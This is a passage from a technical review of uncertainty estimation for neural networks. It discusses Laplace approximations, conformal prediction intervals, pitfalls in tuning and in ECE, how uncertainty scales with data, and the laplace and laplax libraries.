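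They report consistently better uncertainty estimates than other methods that work on an already trained network, with no loss of accuracy and almost no extra time per prediction. However, their ImageNet baseline was a weak form of Laplace. They lacked the resources for more than a diagonal GGN, and Daxberger and colleagues had advised against diagonal matrices. They also argue that computing Hessians makes Laplace hard to scale, which is a fair objection to applying it to all the weights, but much less so to applying it only to the last layer.

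For language models, the adapter experiments described earlier are still the most direct evidence. In those experiments, a single temperature gave most of the improvement in calibration, and newer models had less miscalibration to correct.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Every error bar so far depends on a prior, a noise model and a Gaussian approximation, and can be too narrow if any of them is wrong. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee that requires none of these. In its split form, for regression intervals that should contain 90% of outcomes, it works as follows:

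1. Train a network $f$ and choose a positive scale $\sqrt{v(x)}$ for every input, without using a set of $n$ calibration examples.
2. For each calibration example, compute the scaled error $|y_i-f(x_i)|/\sqrt{v(x_i)}$.
3. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up.
4. For a new input, predict the interval $f(x)\pm q\sqrt{v(x)}$.

With 99 calibration examples, $k=90$. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that the order of the 100 examples carries no information, its scaled error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The scaled error is therefore among the 90 smallest, and the interval contains the outcome, with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however poor the scale is.

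Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, use last-layer Laplace to choose the scale. Their network predicts a noise variance $h^2(x)$ as well as a mean, and

$$v(x)=h^2(x)+\phi(x)^\top\Big(\alpha I+\sum_n\frac{\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top}{h^2(x_n)}\Big)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

The second term is the Laplace variance, with less weight on noisy training examples. It affects how the total width is divided between inputs, while the guarantee comes entirely from the conformal step. If every $v(x)$ were four times as large, the scaled errors and $q$ would halve, and the intervals would stay the same. Conformal regression is therefore a useful test of Laplace, because a badly chosen overall width doesn't affect the result.

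Kim and colleagues tested the method on eight regression data sets. The interval score in the table is the interval's width plus a penalty for outcomes outside it, so lower is better. Changes are relative to using the learned noise variance alone.

| Scale | Coverage | Width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | 90.2% | +16.8% | +25.5% |
| Quantile regression | 90.0% | +40.2% | +31.9% |
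| Learned noise variance | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Learned noise variance plus Laplace | 89.8% | −1.3% | −1.1% |

Learning the noise variance made a large difference. Adding Laplace helped slightly, though the 95% confidence intervals for its gains in width and score exclude zero. On the 20% of test points furthest from the training data in feature space, the score improved by 1.8%.

A simulated problem helps explain the small gain. It had a sparse region with few training points and a dense region with the same noise. With the noise variance alone, intervals were already 4.44 times as wide in the sparse region as in the dense one, and coverage in the sparse region was 90.2%. Adding Laplace changed these figures to 4.40 and 89.9%. Intervals of constant width gave only 84.0% coverage in the sparse region. The network had apparently learned to include its own errors there in the noise variance, so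 the Laplace term added little.

That last figure also shows a limit of the guarantee, which applies only to the average over all inputs. If 95% of inputs are easy and have 92% coverage, the remaining 5% can have as little as 52% and the average is still 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds when new inputs come from a different source than the calibration examples, because the two are not exchangeable. Epistemic uncertainty matters most in this situation, but the Laplace term has no guarantee there either. Kim and colleagues warn that the network may map a very unusual input to familiar features, in which case the Laplace term stays small.

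### How tuning can flatter a method

Outside conformal prediction, the overall width of the error bars has to come from somewhere, usually from the prior precision. Kristiadi and colleagues found that choosing it by likelihood on validation data left the network overconfident on outliers. They therefore added a second term and chose the $\alpha$ that maximises

$$\sum_{n\in\text{validation}}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\mathcal D)+\lambda\sum_{m\in\text{outliers}}\mathcal H\big[p(y\mid x_m,\mathcal D)\big],$$

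where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The second term rewards uncertainty on a chosen set of outliers. Low confidence on similar outliers at test time is then partly a result of the objective. A fair competitor would be a network whose temperature maximises the same sum.

Choosing among versions of a method can have a similar effect. Daxberger and colleagues selected their robust version for its performance under distribution shift, and when they compared versions, they measured detection on the same three unfamiliar data sets that appear in the CIFAR-10 results above. That selection could easily explain the robust version's lead of 0.002 in AUROC over the default.

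Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, give a small example in which tuning matters more than the curvature matrix. They trained a network on noisy samples of a sine wave and set the prior precision in four ways. Grid search varied only the prior precision, while gradient descent also fitted the noise variance. The table gives the NLL of the linearised predictions.

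| Curvature | Evidence, grid search | NLL, grid search | Evidence, gradient descent | NLL, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, last layer | 1.53 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Full, all weights | 0.85 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Low rank | 0.94 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal | 0.77 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 2.58 |

Of the four matrices, the diagonal one is the best in the first column and the full last-layer one is the worst. Their ranks are swapped in the other three columns, so which one to recommend depends on the tuning method. Weber and colleagues meant the example to demonstrate their software, and one small regression problem is weak evidence for which setting is best in general.

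### Why a low ECE is not enough

In the two-class example with logits of 4 and 3, changing the confidence could correct a poor ECE without changing detection. Selecting a method by its ECE on familiar images would also have favoured the default version of Laplace over the robust version, even though the robust version did better on corrupted images.

Sampling noise is another problem. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions, spread evenly over ten bins, with an accuracy of about 80% in each. The observed accuracy of a bin has a standard error of 0.04, so it differs from the true value by about 0.03 on average. ECE averages the absolute differences, which cannot cancel, so its expected value is about 0.03 instead of zero. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little on a test set of this size.

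*Torch-Uncertainty* reports an ECE of 0.01%, or 0.0001, for its temperature-scaled ensemble. The intended figure is probably 0.01, or 1%, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would normally score a few thousandths on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

No single score covers accuracy, calibration and detection, so a useful comparison includes accuracy, NLL, ECE and AUROC. It also includes a temperature-scaled network fitted to the same validation data.

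### Uncertainty as the data grow

A common objection to Bayesian methods is that epistemic uncertainty becomes negligible with enough data. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly this uncertainty falls. With dropout, ensembles and Monte Carlo sampling, it usually followed a power law in the number of training examples, but the exponent varied unpredictably with the architecture and training settings.

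For the linearised Laplace approximation, theory shows more definitely how variance changes with the number of training examples, $N$. The earlier formula for an output's variance is a sum over the GGN's eigenvectors, and each term has the denominator $Nc_i+\alpha$, where $c_i$ is the average curvature per training example along that eigenvector. Once $Nc_i$ is much larger than $\alpha$, the variance along that eigenvector is approximately proportional to $1/N$. With $c_i=0.01$ and $\alpha=1$, the denominator is 2 at 100 examples, 101 at 10,000 and 201 at 20,000. With a larger $\alpha$, it takes more examples to reach the $1/N$ rate, but the rate doesn't change.

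Rosso and colleagues checked this on two crescent-shaped classes, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, the full GGN and between 5 and 500 training points. The curvature grew in proportion to $N$, and the average variance of the logits approached the $1/N$ rate for every prior precision from 0.001 to 1. This confirms the formula in a small problem but does not show that networks with millions of weights reach the same regime, since most directions in their weight space have no curvature.

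The test points also came from the same distribution as the training data. If an input's gradient lies entirely in directions with $c_i=0$, its variance stays at the prior level however many familiar examples we add. The average variance on ordinary test data can therefore shrink while the error bars on unfamiliar inputs stay wide. The $1/N$ rate also doesn't require the model to be right, so the variance can shrink faster than the actual error, as Deng and colleagues suspected of their image networks.

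Uncertainty about a probability can be small even when the logit is uncertain. To first order, the variance of a two-class probability $p$ is $[p(1-p)]^2$ times the variance of the logit. This factor is 0.0625 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p=0.99$, so a very confident network may appear to have almost no epistemic uncertainty.

Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 on growing subsets of question data, with a Laplace approximation over its low-rank adapters, and found that the uncertainty did not decline. They attribute this to the enormous amount of pretraining data. But the curvature in the formula is summed only over the fine-tuning examples, so pretraining can affect the curvature only through the weights it produced. Those weights may already give confident predictions, in which case new examples would add little curvature.

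### Software

Two open-source libraries cover most of the choices described so far. Daxberger and colleagues released laplace for PyTorch with their paper, and Weber and colleagues wrote laplax for JAX. The table describes laplace as of 2021 and laplax as of July 2025.

| | laplace | laplax |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain weights | all, last layer or subnetwork | any set that the user passes in |
| Curvature | GGN or empirical Fisher | Hessian or GGN |
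| Form of the matrix | full, KFAC, diagonal or low rank | full, diagonal or low rank |
| Prior precision | evidence, during or after training; validation data | evidence or a validation score |
| Prediction | linearised or sampled networks | linearised or sampled networks |
| Class probabilities | sampling, extended probit, Laplace bridge | the same, plus pairwise mean field |
| Not yet available | eigenvalue-corrected KFAC | KFAC, Fisher matrices |

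With the laplace library, a user passes in a trained network, then fits the curvature, tunes the prior precision and predicts with one call each. laplace relies on two other libraries to compute the curvature, which limits the curvature matrices available. The laplax library represents the curvature as a function that multiplies a vector by the curvature matrix, so the matrix need not be stored in memory. Users of laplax can replace any step with their own code, and it also includes FSP-Laplace, which places the prior on functions.

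The laplax version of the Laplace bridge differs from the formula given earlier, whose mean did not depend on the overall level of uncertainty. It first multiplies the mean logits by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{C/2}}{\sum_kS_{kk}}}$$

and rescales the variances to match. In the earlier two-class example, the logits were 1.5 and −1.5 with variance 2.25 each. The factor is $\sqrt{1/4.5}=0.47$, and the bridge now gives the first class a probability of 0.804 instead of 0.953, close to the exact 0.806. This explains why Weber and colleagues recommend the bridge for large variances. With variances of only 0.1, however, the factor is 2.24, and the bridge gives 0.999 where the exact average is about 0.95.
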